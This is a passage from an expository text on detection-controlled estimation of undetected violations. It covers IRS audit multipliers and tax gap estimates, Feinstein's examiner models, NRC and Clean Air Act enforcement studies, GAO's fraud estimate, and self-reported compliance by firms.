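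h × f(A) + ∫ f(y) × g(A/y) × (1/y) dy,

with the integral running over every amount y larger than A. (The factor 1/y converts a density for fractions into one for dollars.) For a return on which the examiner finds nothing, the likelihood is the probability that the taxpayer hid nothing plus the probability that the taxpayer hid something and the examiner found none of it.

Feinstein applied this model to random audits of 1982 and 1985 returns from four IRS districts, which he chose to represent the country. He estimated a separate detection effect for each examiner with at least 15 returns in the data, because estimates for examiners with fewer would be unreliable. There were 43 such examiners in each year. By a simple count, the share of returns on which each found evasion ranged from 25% to above 90%.

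| | 1982 returns | 1985 returns |
|---|---|---|
| Returns in the data | 2,267 | 3,050 |
| Examiners with their own effect | 43 | 43 |
| Their share of all cases, weighted | 44% | 40% |
| Average detection by junior examiners | 50% | 34% |
| Average detection by senior examiners | 37% | 52% |
| Multiplier for all understated income | 1.94 | 1.96 |

Overall, examiners found about half of the hidden income in both years. Feinstein also compared his model with one in which examiners find everything, and he strongly rejected the latter. The finding that examiners differ is more secure than the 50% estimate, because it does not depend on an assumption about how much the best examiners miss.

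Senior examiners appear clearly worse than junior ones in 1982 and clearly better in 1985. Feinstein suggests that their relative quality improved, but a reversal this large within three years is hard to believe. Perhaps the two groups received different kinds of returns, in ways the model did not capture.

The article's introduction gives ±0.42 for the 1982 multiplier and ±0.49 for the 1985 multiplier as 90% confidence intervals, but a note to the table of multipliers labels the same numbers as standard errors. If they are 90% intervals, the 1982 multiplier lies between 1.52 and 2.36. If they are standard errors, the 90% interval is 1.25 to 2.63, and examiners may have found anything from 38% to 80% of hidden income. The text next to the table gives intervals of roughly 1.60 to 2.4, which suggests that the ± figures are 90% intervals. Both intervals assume that the model is correct.

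To turn detection rates into a multiplier, Feinstein averaged the examiners' rates, weighted by caseload, and divided one by the result. This gives the right total only if examiners find about the same share of large and small amounts. Suppose one taxpayer hides $1,000, of which an examiner finds 80%, and another hides $9,000, of which an examiner finds 20%. The average detection rate is 50%, which implies a multiplier of 2, but the examiners found only $2,600 of $10,000, so the correct multiplier is 3.8. If examiners are better at finding large amounts, the multiplier is too high. Feinstein mentioned weighting by the amount of evasion expected on each return instead, but did not use this method.

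### The puzzle of deductions

A taxpayer can understate taxable income by leaving out earnings or by claiming deductions that are too large. Tax officials generally expect overstated deductions to be easier to find, because the taxpayer has listed them on the return and the examiner can ask for the receipts, whereas undeclared cash leaves no such record.

Feinstein estimated hidden income and overstated deductions separately for 1982, using four equations instead of two. The estimated detection rate was slightly lower for overstated deductions than for hidden income, both on average and among the 43 examiners. He calls this "somewhat troubling" and takes it as a warning about the absolute level of estimated detection rates.

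He then tried an alternative that agrees better with what officials expect. It assumes that examiners find every overstated deduction and applies a multiplier only to hidden income. For 1982 this hardly changes the overall multiplier, which becomes 2.01. For 1985 it raises the overall multiplier from 1.96 to 2.77, because the multiplier for hidden income alone was 3.03 and hidden income made up 87% of what examiners found. The change in assumption alone therefore raises the estimated total for 1985 by about 40%.

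Feinstein had more confidence in the figures near 2, partly because the IRS had reached a similar total by re-examining returns with additional documents. For individuals who filed a return for 1982, he estimated the tax gap at $47.0 billion, and the IRS estimated it at $46.2 billion. This agreement is useful evidence because the two methods have little in common, but both totals could omit income that appears in no document and that even the best examiners cannot find. The IRS later used versions of DCE in its own estimates.

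### Why the overall level is hard to determine

Feinstein illustrates the identification problem with a model in which both probabilities are exponential functions. A taxpayer evades with probability p₀ × exp(x₁β₁), where p₀ is the average rate of evasion and the second factor raises or lowers it for a particular taxpayer. An examiner finds evasion with probability q₀ × exp(x₂β₂), where q₀ is the average detection rate. The probability of a recorded violation is then

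p₀q₀ × exp(x₁β₁ + x₂β₂).

The records can determine the product p₀q₀ but not its two parts.

Three things can help. One is a variable that affects only violation or only detection. When examiners are randomly assigned, their identity affects only detection, because taxpayers did not know who would audit them when they filed. Such a variable helps show whether a difference in recorded rates comes from conduct or detection. In the exponential model, the levels still remain unknown, just as comparing the three examiners revealed their relative skill but not the prevalence of violations.

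The problem is worse if the violation and detection equations use exactly the same explanatory variables. Cohen (2007), in *Gains, Claims and Pains*, a thesis on workplace safety, points out that the two equations can then be swapped. A model in which 40% of firms violate and inspectors find 70% of violations predicts the same records as one in which 70% violate and inspectors find 40%.

The shape of the curves can also help in estimating prevalence. Detection cannot exceed 100%, so the curve Φ flattens as it approaches that limit. Suppose inspectors with no training, one year of training and two years of training record violations at 20%, 34% and 39% of firms. The rate seems to be levelling off at about 40%. Under the assumption that each year of training adds the same amount to the detection score, the levelling-off implies that trained inspectors find nearly all violations, and the estimated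 prevalence is 40%. But training may stop helping once inspectors find 60% of violations, in which case the prevalence would be about 65%. The choice between the two estimates depends entirely on an assumption about how training affects detection.

Cohen gives conditions under which this approach can work even in theory. At least one of the two equations must use a curve with a suitable shape, such as Φ, and must include a variable that takes at least three values, has a real effect in that equation and has no influence on the other. If the variable takes only two values, the data provide too few facts to determine the unknowns.

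Cohen also disputes Feinstein's claim that the exponential model is the only standard form for which identification of the levels formally fails. He shows that identification can also fail when both probabilities are linear. Doubling every violation probability and halving every detection probability then changes no prediction, as long as no probability rises above one. This counterexample is correct, and it matters in practice because most smooth curves are nearly straight over a short range. If the facts about firms and inspectors vary little, the estimate of prevalence will be very imprecise even if the model is technically identified.

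The assumed distribution was a weak point in the tax study too. Feinstein found that a normal distribution fitted the hidden amounts badly, probably because a few people hid very large sums. A different distribution might fit better and give a different estimate of the detection rate.

The third and best remedy is a reference group. After discussions with IRS researchers, Feinstein proposed that the agency give a set of reference cases to some outstanding examiners. If such a team audited a random sample in the three-examiner example and found violations on 45% of returns, the prevalence would be at least 45%. If the team missed almost nothing, the multiplier would be 2.25, and the three ordinary examiners would have detection rates of 67%, 44% and 22%.

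Without such a team, DCE in effect creates a reference group by assigning the highest detection rates to the examiners who do best in the data. Across Feinstein's models, these examiners find from about 75% to over 90% of hidden income. No separate evidence confirms these figures.

Cohen's own application shows that estimates can depend heavily on one doubtful variable. He analysed 1,963 planned OSHA inspections of paper manufacturers from 1995 to 2005, which recorded an average of 2.75 serious violations. His model estimated a true average of about 6 and a detection rate of 51%. To separate detection from violation, he used the time a case took to resolve. Inspectors who spend longer at a plant probably find more, but cases with many violations also take longer to resolve, partly because firms appeal. Cohen recognised this problem and added a measure of the inspector's suspicion, but that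 measure was also based partly on the length of the case. His 51% is therefore weak support for Feinstein's 50%, even though the two figures are close.

### Uneven assignment and false findings

Examiners who receive different kinds of returns can produce the same pattern as examiners who differ in skill. Suppose three examiners each detect half of the violations in the returns they examine, but 60% of the first examiner's returns contain violations, compared with 40% of the second's and 20% of the third's. They will record violations on 30%, 20% and 10% of returns, as in the earlier example. An analyst who assumes random assignment will conclude that the first examiner detects three times as large a share of violations as the third, although both detect half.

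Uneven assignment of examiners also distorts comparisons between groups of taxpayers, just as fixed territories distort comparisons between neighbourhoods. If an office gives business owners to its best examiners, DCE can correct for this as long as the data identify business owners and some examiners audit both business owners and other taxpayers. It cannot correct for assignments made for unrecorded reasons, such as a manager's habit of giving suspicious returns to a particular examiner.

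Feinstein tested for one kind of unrecorded link between evasion and detection by letting their error terms correlate. The best estimate of the correlation for 1982 was 0.8, so taxpayers who were more likely to hide income than the recorded variables predicted also tended to be more likely to be caught than predicted. This makes sense if examiners search harder when they notice signs that are not in the data, such as an expensive car. In this version of the model, examiners' detection rates ranged only from 40% to 70%, which suggests that some of the apparent difference in their skill came from differences in the returns they examined.

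The result needs some caution because the reported fit is worse for this version than for the basic one (log likelihoods of −3,582 and −3,364). Allowing a correlation cannot by itself make the best fit worse, so either the two versions differ in some other way or the estimation did not reach the best-fitting values.

False findings are especially harmful to DCE because they can make a careless examiner appear highly skilled. Suppose 20% of returns contain a violation. The first examiner finds every violation but also wrongly records violations on 12.5% of the correct returns. The second finds every violation and records no false ones, and the third finds half and records no false ones. Their recorded rates are again 30%, 20% and 10%. Under DCE, the first examiner would appear the most skilled, and the estimated prevalence would be at least 30%, with a multiplier of at least 1.5. The true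 multiplier is 1, because the false violations offset the missed ones. A second examination of recorded violations, as described in the previous section, would reveal the false findings, and it should start with the examiners who have the highest rates.

### Nuclear power plants

Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, applied the same reasoning to more than 1,000 inspections by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees commercial reactors. He modeled whether an inspection period produced any violation and how many it produced, using the Poisson distribution for the counts. If violations follow a Poisson distribution with an average of λ and inspectors independently find each one with probability d, the number they record also follows a Poisson distribution, with an average of λ × d. Counts therefore have the same problem as yes-or-no records,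 because they depend on λ and d only through their product.

Feinstein also allowed for violations that last from one inspection to the next. Suppose ten new violations arise at a plant between inspections, and the operator fixes only those that inspectors find. An inspector who finds 20% of the first ten leaves eight, so with ten new ones, 18 are present at the next visit. A second inspector who finds 80% will then record about 14. If the first inspector had also found 80%, only 12 would have been present at the second visit, and the second inspector would have recorded about ten. An analyst who ignored the backlog would think the plant's conduct had been worse in the first case, although the only difference was the first inspector's detection rate.

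He used the models to rank plants by their tendency to violate, to compare detection rates among inspectors, and to study how undetected violations relate to "abnormal occurrences" (safety incidents at the plants). The incidents are useful because, like the outbreak figures for Florida's restaurants, they are evidence from outside the inspection records.

More recently, Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025) found in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* that the NRC disproportionately sends less experienced inspectors to plants far from its regional offices. If remote plants also violate more often, perhaps because they find it harder to recruit staff, inexperienced inspectors will encounter more violations and appear better at detecting them than they are. Including distance in the violation equation would help, provided that inspectors with different levels of experience visited plants at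 similar distances.

Differences in judgement are another difficulty. In a report on the NRC's oversight, GAO noted that staff must use professional judgement to decide whether a concern raised by an inspection is a violation and how severe it is. Two inspectors may therefore record the same faulty valve differently. DCE would treat this as a difference in detection, even if the lenient inspector was right.

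### Air pollution in poor and Hispanic communities

DCE is well suited to comparing neighbourhoods, because a low recorded violation rate in a poor area may mean that factories are complying or that officials are inattentive. In *Compliance Bias and Environmental (In)Justice* (2013), Konisky and Reenock tried to separate these explanations under the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, which state agencies largely enforce.

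Konisky and Reenock expected officials to miss more violations in poor and minority communities, and firms there to comply less. Residents with less money and political influence are less able to notice and protest against a missed violation, so an official risks less by missing one. Firms that expect lax enforcement then have less reason to comply. Konisky and Reenock call the failure to detect violators *compliance bias*.

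Their data covered 40,224 facilities a year from 2001 to 2004, and they analysed 153,580 yearly records. They counted a facility as a recorded violator if the authorities listed it as a "high priority violator" at any time in the year. This status is for serious breaches, usually of emission limits, so they considered false findings extremely rare. They used the all-or-none model but let the two error terms correlate.

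The results matched their expectations for poor and Hispanic communities. In areas with more Hispanic residents or lower income and education, facilities were more likely to violate the law, and officials were less likely to record the violation. The share of African American residents had no significant effect on either. Konisky and Reenock suggest that there may have been no bias, or that the environmental justice movement was by then well established in many African American communities and had given facilities more reason to comply.

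Konisky and Reenock also looked at what might reduce the bias. They calculated how many more violators would go undetected among about 6,900 facilities if the Hispanic share of the local population rose by ten percentage points. The increase was about 150 in areas without organised environmental justice groups and nearly 50 in areas where such groups were strongest. It was nearly 140 where senior managers in the state agency had the authority to sign enforcement actions, and about 80 where field officers did. Konisky and Reenock think managers have more reason to overlook violations because outsiders judge an agency by its compliance rate.

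These results depend heavily on how the model divides recorded violations between conduct and detection. Its estimated effects on the two scores are almost mirror images:

| Change | Effect on the violation score | Effect on the detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic share ten points higher | +0.069 | −0.069 |
| Class index (income and education) one unit higher | −0.063 | +0.064 |
| Democratic governor | −0.162 | +0.158 |
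| Year 2004 instead of 2001 | −0.250 | +0.219 |

When violation rises and detection falls by similar amounts, the recorded rate may hardly change. The theory predicts opposite effects, because firms should violate more where they expect officials to miss more. But the same pattern could appear if the data allowed a good estimate of the product of the two probabilities but not of each one. Confirming the result with pollution measurements would be reassuring.

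The variables that separate the two equations are also open to question. Konisky and Reenock assume that the level at which an agency signs enforcement actions affects detection but not firms' conduct, which is plausible because few firms would know or care who signs. However, the variable differs only between states, which also differ in many other ways.

They make the same assumption about punishment in the previous year, which is harder to accept because a facility that the state has just fined may well be more or less likely than others to violate again. The estimated effect of a state enforcement action on the detection score is also very large, at 5.5. It implies that officials record practically every violation at a recently punished facility, which makes these facilities the model's reference group. Some of them may have been listed only because last year's case was still open, and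 their listing would then be weak evidence of how well officials find new violations.

The study's detection rate also has a broader meaning than Feinstein's. His data contained only audited returns, while Konisky and Reenock included all facilities that states must report to the federal government, including those not inspected that year. A violation could go unrecorded because no inspector came, the inspector missed it, or a manager decided not to record it. More inspections would address only the first cause, and the model does not estimate how common each cause is.

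## Audit multipliers in the US tax gap estimates

The IRS uses detection-controlled estimation to estimate part of the *tax gap*, which is the tax legally owed for a year minus the tax paid voluntarily and on time. For 2014–2016, the errors that examiners found in random audits, scaled up to all individual returns, came to $145 billion a year in income tax. The IRS added $133 billion for income it believes the examiners missed, bringing the total to $278 billion. The *audit multiplier*, the estimated total divided by what examiners detected, is 1.9.

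### The 1976 study

Employers, banks and others send the IRS *information documents*, such as the W-2 form for wages, which show what they paid each taxpayer. In the random audits of 1976 returns, examiners worked without these documents, and the IRS later compared their findings with them. According to Risler and colleagues, for every $1.00 of unreported income that examiners found and that also appeared in the documents, they missed another $2.28. The true total was therefore 3.28 times what they found, a detection rate of about 30%.

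The IRS then began to multiply the income that examiners found without documents, typically by 3.28. Suppose examiners find $100 million, of which $70 million appears in documents. The estimate is 70 + 30 × 3.28, or about $168 million, so the overall multiplier is about 1.7.

This calculation is open to doubt because the study measured how well examiners find income that leaves a paper trail, and the IRS applied the result to income that leaves none. A cash payment to a plumber may be harder to find than an undeclared dividend, because no bank or company has a record of it. It may also be easier, because examiners know to look for cash in a plumber's bank account and have little reason to suspect the dividend. It is impossible to tell from the 1976 figures which is true. The IRS did not repeat the comparison, since examiners in its later studies had the documents from the start.

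### Four multipliers for 2001

For tax year 2001, the IRS replaced the single figure with results from detection-controlled estimation. It hired Brian Erard and Jonathan Feinstein to extend Feinstein's model to cover different kinds of income separately. It then reduced their results to four multipliers, which it applied to the understatements that examiners found in face-to-face audits.

| Kind of income | No business income and total below $100,000 | All other returns |
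|---|---|---|
| High visibility (wages, interest, dividends, pensions, capital gains) | 2.009 (50%) | 2.340 (43%) |
| Low visibility (business, farm, partnership and rental income) | 4.158 (24%) | 3.348 (30%) |

(The percentages are the detection rates that the multipliers imply. The total excludes losses.)

If an examiner found $1,000 of undeclared rent, the IRS counted it as $4,158 on a nurse's return and $3,348 on a plumber's. The difference is plausible, because an examiner already going through a plumber's books is more likely to notice other income.

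Multiplying by 4.158 leaves a zero unchanged, so if an examiner finds no unreported income on a return, the estimate for that taxpayer stays at zero. The method assigns all the undetected income to taxpayers whose examiners found some. The total may be right, but the IRS cannot use such data to study who hides income.

### Simulating undetected income

Since the 2006 estimates, the IRS has instead assigned undetected income to individual returns by simulation. For each kind of income on each audited return, a computer goes through these steps:

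1. It calculates the probability that the return contains undetected income, given whether the examiner found any.
2. It predicts the total unreported income, detected and undetected, that the return would have if some went undetected.
3. It draws a random number between 0 and 1.
4. If the number is no higher than the probability from step 1, it assigns the predicted total to the return. Otherwise it keeps the examiner's figure.
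5. It weights the results and adds them up to estimate unreported income for all taxpayers.

Suppose an examiner finds $2,000 of hidden business income on a return. The model estimates a 30% probability that the return has more, and a total of $9,000 if it does. A random draw of 0.21, which is below 0.3, raises the return's hidden income to $9,000, while a draw of 0.64 leaves it at $2,000. Over many draws, the average is 0.3 × 9,000 + 0.7 × 2,000, or $4,100.

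Returns on which the examiner found nothing can now also be assigned undetected income. If 1,000 such returns each have a 2% probability of having $5,000 of undetected income, about 20 are assigned $5,000 and the rest stay at zero. Adding $100 to each of the 1,000 returns would give the same total, but it would count every honest taxpayer in the group as underreporting by $100. It could also give the wrong tax, because tax rates rise with income and some credits shrink as income grows.

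The IRS repeats the random draws ten times. A tax calculator then works out the tax on each return as filed and again with one kind of missing income added, and records the difference. The IRS averages the ten results for each kind of income.

The probabilities come from equations like those in the previous section. The minimum is again usually 15 returns per examiner, but it now applies separately to each kind of income. To get enough data, the IRS combines several kinds of income in one detection equation. Partnership income, capital gains and rents share an equation, so the adjustment for partnership income depends partly on how examiners perform on capital gains and rents.

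Even with shared equations, the model does not cover tips, because the IRS had too few audited returns to estimate what examiners missed. The IRS instead assumed that people understate tips at the rate examiners detected for business owners' profits.

### What the adjustment adds

The effect varies greatly between lines of the tax return. These are the annual averages for 2014–2016 from Risler and colleagues:

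| Source of the error | Before adjustment | After adjustment | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole proprietors (non-farm) | $34bn | $80bn | 2.3 |
| Partnerships, S corporations, estates and trusts | $6bn | $25bn | 4.2 |
| Rents and royalties | $6bn | $21bn | 3.3 |
| Capital gains | $4bn | $18bn | 4.5 |
| Wages, salaries and tips | $3bn | $7bn | 2.7 |
| Deductions | $20bn | $22bn | 1.1 |
| Earned Income Tax Credit | $24bn | $28bn | 1.2 |
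| All individual underreporting | $145bn | $278bn | 1.9 |

(The IRS calculated the multipliers from unrounded figures. A sole proprietor is someone who owns an unincorporated business alone. S corporations, like partnerships, generally pass their profits to their owners, who pay the tax.)

About $121 billion of the added $133 billion comes from lines that report income, including $46 billion from sole proprietors. Estimated overstatement of deductions hardly changes, because the IRS models only undetected income. In effect, it assumes that examiners find every overstated deduction, as Feinstein did in the alternative version of his model. Estimated overpayments of the credit rise because a family with more income than it declared usually qualifies for a smaller payment.

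The adjustment lowers credits' share of the estimated gap from 27% to 15% and raises the share of partnerships and similar businesses from 4% to 9%. Based only on what examiners found, false claims for credits would appear to cost six times as much as hidden partnership income, but the adjusted ratio is below two.

Another $8 billion of the increase comes from what the IRS calls unallocated marginal effects, which rise from $3 billion to $11 billion. They arise because the tax calculator adds one kind of income at a time. For example, if a taxpayer hid $10,000 of rent and $10,000 of capital gains, either amount alone might fall in the 22% bracket, while together they push $5,000 into the 24% bracket. The separate calculations give $2,200 each, or $4,400 in total, but the tax on both together is $4,500. The $100 difference is unallocated because it results from the combination and not from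 either kind of income alone.

### Small changes in a low detection rate

The estimated total is the amount found divided by the detection rate, so a given error in the rate changes the estimate most when the rate is low. The table shows how much an estimate based on $10 billion of detected underreporting rises when the assumed rate falls by five percentage points.

| Change in the assumed rate | Change in the total | Increase |
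|---|---|---|
| 80% to 75% | $12.5bn to $13.3bn | 7% |
| 50% to 45% | $20bn to $22.2bn | 11% |
| 25% to 20% | $40bn to $50bn | 25% |
| 10% to 5% | $100bn to $200bn | 100% |

The errors are also lopsided. If the true rate could be five points above or below 25%, the total could be anywhere from $33 billion to $50 billion, with a central estimate of $40 billion.

The partnership line is in this sensitive range. Finding $6 billion out of $25 billion is a detection rate of 24%. The total would be $21 billion at a detection rate of 29%, $32 billion at 19%, and $60 billion at 10%. The IRS publishes no margin of error for any of these figures. According to GAO, that is because the parts of the tax gap are estimated with different methods whose errors are hard to combine.

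The level also depends on how much the best examiners miss. GAO describes the adjustment as an estimate of what a hypothetical "best" examiner would have found on every return. If that examiner would still miss a fifth of hidden income, and tax rises in proportion to income, the $191 billion that the IRS attributes to the income lines becomes about $239 billion, and individual underreporting rises from $278 billion to about $326 billion. False findings, by contrast, make the estimate too high.

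### Why a multiplier does not transfer

The multiplier of 1.9 applies to tax dollars in one set of random audits from one period. Because the figure is easy to remember, it is easy to misuse outside that context.

An audit multiplier corrects for income that auditors miss, but not for how the agency chose whom to audit. Suppose an agency audits 1,000 suspicious returns out of 100,000 and finds $10,000 on each, half of what each taxpayer hid. A multiplier of 2 correctly gives $20,000 a return, or $20 million for the audited group. Applying that $20,000 to all 100,000 returns gives $2 billion, but if the other 99,000 taxpayers hid an average of $3,000, the true total is $317 million. Ordinary audits also cover fewer items than random ones, so their detection rate may differ.

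The IRS does not apply its multipliers for individual taxpayers to small corporations, those with assets below $10 million. It has no full programme of random audits for these corporations, and its ordinary audits cover fewer than 1% of them a year. It therefore jointly models which corporations examiners audit and what they find. For 2014–2016, this gives an estimated tax gap of $14 billion a year, with small corporations reporting only 41% of the tax they owed.

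Like the Polish researchers, the IRS analysts tried to allow for unrecorded reasons for an inspection. But their estimate of the correlation between these reasons and understated tax was unstable. It sometimes moved towards −1, which would mean that the returns least likely to be audited were the most likely to understate tax, and the estimated gap became far too large. They set the correlation to zero, so the result depends on the assumption that recorded characteristics explain which returns were audited. The model also does not account for tax that examiners miss. Multiplying the $14 billion by 1.9 would not correct this, because the 1.9 comes from audits of individuals.

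A multiplier can also go out of date. For the 2006 estimates, the IRS took its detection rates from 2001 audits and assumed that examiners were still about as good at finding unreported income. Suppose taxpayers hide $100 billion in both years, but examiners find 40% of it in the first year and 50% in the second. The old multiplier of 2.5 turns the $50 billion found in the second year into $125 billion, so better auditing looks like a 25% rise in evasion.

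The IRS estimated that taxpayers failed to report 63% of income with little or no information reporting in 2008–2010 and 55% in 2011–2013. Between those two estimates, it also stopped using detection results from earlier years and began using predictions for the audited returns themselves. Taxpayers may have become more honest, but the change of method could also have caused some or all of the drop.

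Multipliers differ between lines of the tax return, so other offences need their own. Applying the overall multiplier of 1.9 to each line separately would give $11 billion instead of $25 billion for partnerships and similar businesses, and $72 billion instead of $42 billion for credits. A labour inspectorate would have no reason to expect 1.9 to be more accurate for unregistered workers.

A multiplier for dollars does not work for counts of people. GAO found that examiners detected understated business income for about 65% of sole proprietors. Multiplying that share by the dollar multiplier of 2.3 gives about 150%, which is impossible. The mistake is less obvious when the starting figure is low. Suppose 40 out of 100 taxpayers each hide $1,000, and examiners find half the hidden income of 36 of them and miss the other four completely. They find $18,000 of $40,000, so the multiplier for dollars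 is 2.2. The multiplier for violators is only 40/36, or 1.1, because finding part of a person's hidden income is enough to count that person as a violator.

### Who holds the undetected income

The IRS has little information on how the tax gap is distributed by income, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Tax Gap*. Economists disagree about this distribution, which bears on whom the agency should audit and how unequal American incomes are.

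Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2021), in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, argue that random audits miss much of what the rich hide. Concealing income offshore or inside a chain of partnerships costs money, so it is worthwhile mainly for people with a lot to hide and a fairly high risk of an audit. Ordinary examiners rarely uncover this evasion. After correcting for it, the researchers estimate that unreported income rises from 7% of true income in the bottom half of the distribution to more than 20% in the top 1%, including six percentage points of sophisticated evasion that random audits do not detect.

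The IRS told GAO that even top examiners might not consistently detect all noncompliance by partnerships and S corporations or in offshore accounts. In an IRS pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers and the examiners who do the random audits independently reviewed returns with incomes above $30 million, and the two groups generally identified different potential problems. If the random-audit examiners generally miss the problems that the specialists identify, comparing those examiners with one another cannot reveal the missing tax. However, the pilot compared only the examiners' suspicions, so it does not show how much tax was missing.

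Gerald Auten and David Splinter object to how such studies allocate undetected income. In *Income Inequality in the United States* (2024), they estimate that the top 1%'s share of income is smaller and has grown more slowly than other studies of tax data report, partly because Auten and Splinter assign less of the undetected income to the top.

A multiplier can produce the right total for hidden income but allocate it to the wrong taxpayers. Suppose ten business owners each earn $100,000 and report $70,000. Examiners find the full $30,000 on three of the returns and nothing on the other seven. They found $90,000 of the $300,000 hidden, so the correct multiplier is 3.33. Applying it to the three owners' detected income gives each of them $100,000 of hidden income. They appear to earn $170,000 and hide 59% of it, while the other seven appear to earn $70,000 and report all of it. The total is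 still $300,000, but evasion wrongly appears to be concentrated among high earners. Simulation reduces this problem by assigning some hidden income to returns with no findings, though it also depends on the model's probabilities.

The results also depend on whether researchers rank people by reported or true income. Someone who reports $20,000 and hides $980,000 is poor by the first measure and rich by the second. The random audits of people who reported a loss or no income showed how unreliable reported income can be.

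The two arguments mostly concern different income. Ordinary examiners do not find the income behind the six percentage points of sophisticated evasion, so neither the $145 billion nor the IRS's adjustment is likely to include much of it. The objection about allocation applies to the rest of the 20%, part of which comes from adjustments for undetected income. Guyton and colleagues are probably right that random audits understate evasion at the top of the income distribution, but the 20% estimate is much less certain.

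### GAO's criticism of the adjustment

The IRS believes its examiners miss nearly half of individual underreporting, and GAO's 2024 report criticised it for not examining why. The researchers who calculate the adjustment told GAO that they do not tell the audit division where it may be missing income or how it might train examiners better. Officials in that division, which carries out the audits, were unfamiliar with detection-controlled estimation. The IRS should have discussed the missed underreporting with the examiners' managers.

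The researchers said they cannot easily test the method in the field because the IRS cannot audit the same taxpayer twice. They suggested checking whether an examiner's experience or pay grade explains how much the examiner is estimated to miss, and whether the estimates are consistent over time. These checks could improve training, but they would not show whether the $133 billion is right, since consistent estimates can still be too high or too low overall. The pilot with wealthy taxpayers is more promising because two groups can review the same return within one audit. Extending it to complete examinations of a random sample would provide the reference group that Feinstein proposed.

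Smaller samples will make the current method harder to use. An examiner who handled 50 suitable returns when the IRS audited 14,000 a year would handle about 14 with the same share of 4,000 audits, just below the usual minimum of 15.

The IRS agreed with GAO's recommendation to analyse the causes, but the recommendation remains open. Johnson, who started an IRS research programme on better ways to identify underreported tax, writes that the programme is still running and uses machine learning. Machine-learning models could predict more accurately which returns contain errors that examiners would find. Without data from another source, however, the IRS can't train them to detect income that no examiner has ever found.

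### The delayed update

The IRS planned to publish a tax gap update in autumn 2025 but apparently had not done so by 25 September 2026, when GAO described 2022 as the latest year with an estimate of total tax owed.

The IRS may have been poorly prepared to lose experienced staff. According to Don't Mess With Taxes, a tax blog, the Treasury's inspector general found that the research office had no written rules on how often to publish estimates or on internal deadlines. The office relied on what staff remembered from earlier rounds. The inspector general warned that unexpected departures could harm the quality and timing of the work.

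The projection of $696 billion for 2022 seems to assume that compliance did not change, but people still cite it as if it were a measurement. CFO Dive, a business news site, wrote that wrongdoers had widened the gap to that amount. The adjustment for undetected individual income made up 27% of the gap in 2014–2016. If that share stayed the same, about $187 billion of the $696 billion is tax on income that examiners did not find.

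### GAO's estimate of tax fraud

GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimates the annual federal loss from fraud at between $116 billion and $304 billion, based on data from 2018 to 2024. The range equals about 2% to 6% of the tax owed for 2022. The estimate covers only deliberate conduct, whereas the tax gap also includes honest mistakes.

GAO combined the results of three *Monte Carlo* simulations, in which a computer repeatedly draws values for the uncertain inputs and records the spread of the results. The first uses IRS records of proven fraud and detected potential fraud. The second estimates detected and undetected potential fraud within the tax gap. The third covers tax evasion in the shadow economy, meaning business that people deliberately hide from the government.

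The range from such a simulation depends on its assumptions. Suppose an analyst knows that the tax gap is $600 billion and thinks that fraud makes up between 20% and 40% of it, with every value equally likely. After thousands of draws, the middle 90% of the results lie between $126 billion and $234 billion. Those limits come entirely from the analyst's judgement about the share, which more draws would not improve.

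GAO had to make a judgement of this kind because nobody has measured how much of the tax gap is deliberate. It had reported in 2024 that the IRS lacks the data to separate deliberate errors from unintentional ones. GAO's estimate of undetected fraud in the tax gap presumably also relies on the IRS adjustment that it had criticised.

The head of the IRS, Frank Bisignano, objected that GAO's definition of fraud was too broad and that other common kinds of noncompliance could explain some of what GAO counted, as Reilly reports in *Tax fraud could cost US more than $300 billion annually, GAO finds*. The definition is fairly narrow, since it requires wilful misrepresentation, but it is difficult to apply. GAO's October 2026 blog post, *Tax Fraud Costs Up to $304 Billion Each Year*, gives as an example of evasion a taxpayer who claims the Earned Income Tax Credit without qualifying for it. The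 return can look the same whether the taxpayer knows the claim is false, which is fraud, or is a separated parent who misunderstands which parent may claim the child, which is a mistake.

Bisignano's objection is therefore strongest against the "potential" fraud in the estimate, where no court has established intent. But counting only proven fraud would greatly understate the total, because courts see only the cases that the IRS detects and prosecutors pursue. Random audits in which examiners also recorded signs of intent, such as a second set of books, would give both sides better evidence.

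## What firms and people report about their own violations

A taxpayer who hides cash knows how much, even if no examiner finds it. Agencies and researchers therefore often ask people and firms to report on their own compliance. These *self-reports* avoid two problems with inspections, because nobody has to choose whom to inspect and the person answering often knows the facts. But that person may lose money or face more serious consequences for telling the truth.

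Four kinds of self-report are common. One comes from an outside auditor, but is included here because the firm chooses and pays the auditor.

| Kind | Who reports | What honesty can cost | Who is missing | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory monitoring data | The firm, on a fixed schedule | A fine or closer scrutiny | Firms that file late or never | Too few violations |
| Voluntary disclosure | A firm that comes forward | Repairs and a reduced penalty | Firms that never looked or kept quiet | Far too few |
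| Audit paid for by the firm | The auditor | The auditor's next contract, and a penalty for the firm | Firms that file no audit | Too few |
| Anonymous survey | An individual | Embarrassment, or punishment if the promise of anonymity fails | People who refuse or whom the survey cannot reach | Usually too few, though careless answers can add false ones |

### Monthly reports from paper mills

Large American paper mills measure their own wastewater and report the results to the regulator every month. In *The Impact of Fines, Enforcement Actions, and Inspections on Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward studied 217 of these mills from 1988 to 1996. Of these, 99 reported exceeding a legal limit at least once, which means many mills were willing to report a violation.

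No one had measured the discharges independently, so Shimshack and Ward looked for signs of dishonesty in what mills reported around inspections. Reported discharges should be higher at the time of an inspection if mills under-report when no inspector is present, and lower if they run cleaner for the inspector's benefit. After allowing for the possibility that regulators target dirty mills, they found only a small and statistically insignificant relationship between inspections and reported discharges.

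This result is weaker than it looks because the test cannot detect a mill that under-reports all the time. Such a mill could often have continued to under-report during an inspection, because inspectors took their own samples in only two of the five types of inspection and had to discuss their plan with the operator before they started. Shimshack and Ward call their test imperfect and say the ideal one would be a secret, random check by the regulator.

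These mills had good reason to report honestly. Regulators recorded 423 violations but imposed only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000, so reporting a violation usually cost a mill little. Deliberate misreporting is a crime and could have led to prosecution. The same mills might have reported differently if every violation had brought a large fine.

### Self-audits in Norway

Telle (2012) analysed a more direct test in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*. In a small experiment, the Norwegian environment agency randomly assigned firms to either audit themselves or receive an on-site audit. The firms did not know they were part of an experiment. Since the groups differed only by chance, they should have broken the rules about equally often, but the on-site audits found more violations than the self-audits.

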